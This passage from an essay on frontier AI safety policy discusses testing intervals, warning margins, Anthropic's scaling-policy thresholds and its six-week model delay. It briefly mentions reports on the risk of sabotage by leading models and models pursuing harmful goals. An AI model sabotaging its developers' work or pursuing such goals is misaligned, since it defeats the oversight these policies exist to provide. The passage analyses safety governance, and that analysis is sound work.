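If tests are run every six months, roughly halving the doubling time cuts the warning by 85%. To restore eight months of warning, the developer would have to lower the warning level to about a fifteenth of the dangerous one. Measurement errors can also reduce the warning. If the estimated horizon is too short by a factor of 2.3, the model is already 1.2 doublings further along than estimated, which shortens the warning by 4.3 months on the faster trend.

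Developers can test their models each time compute increases by a set amount, so that those who scale up faster also test more often. But better scaffolding or post-training can improve a model without a large increase in compute, so developers also need to test at regular time intervals.

Anthropic's early policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed one set of its tests to provide this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly. In the same review, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, so that testers would not have to rush to draw out a model's abilities. That was reasonable when progress was slower, but the longer interval becomes riskier as doubling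 times fall.

### What one developer has promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). In it, the company promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from pursuing harmful goals.

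One threshold in the policy, for AI that automates AI research, doesn't depend on a list of abilities. A model can cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider it crossed if overall progress doubles, AI research by AI is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely. This is a sensible trigger for broader testing because a sudden rise in general ability could bring many unlisted abilities with it.

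Anthropic defines a doubling of the pace as two years' progress in one. If compute and better methods together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, a doubling means an 81-fold gain. The old sixfold margin would last almost ten months at the normal pace and about five at double that pace.

It may be hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, because estimates of the pace of progress are as uncertain as METR's estimate for Anthropic was. Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, which would give the policy a clearer margin.

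Acting when a danger becomes hard to rule out gives more time than waiting for proof, and Anthropic has sometimes acted before a model crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any new leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6.

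A margin between the warning level and the dangerous level doesn't help if an ability crosses both between two tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) notes, as one limit of its analysis, that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they wait for firm evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. If they act without understanding the technology, their measures may be poorly designed, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*. The international report finds robust evidence for some dangers, including AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security. For dangers from future abilities, researchers rely on models, laboratory studies and theory.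 The report recommends no particular policy, but CADE's summary highlights its call for layers of safeguards, better detection tools and stronger institutions.

It's hard to say how much precaution an unspecified ability justifies. Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and would halve the damage from a $10 billion disaster. It pays for itself if the disaster has more than a 0.2% chance of happening each year. If the damage would be $1 trillion, anything above a 0.002% chance is enough. Nobody can estimate either the chance or the damage for an ability nobody has described, so the same reasoning could justify a six-week delay or a permanent ban.

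Delay can also increase the danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. In February 2026 the company replaced this with separate plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but any company can use it to justify continuing, and Anthropic itself concludes that outside bodies should judge whether developers' systems are safe.

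The objection is weaker against measures that are cheap, reversible and useful whatever the ability turns out to be, such as monitoring how people use a model, reporting incidents, releasing a model in stages and being able to withdraw it quickly. A restricted release, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, could also give people time to respond to an ability that nobody had predicted. Longer delays need a stronger case, and a fixed end date with stated conditions for extending it would limit their drawbacks. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next leading model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The delay therefore has a review date, but the company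 judges its own progress.
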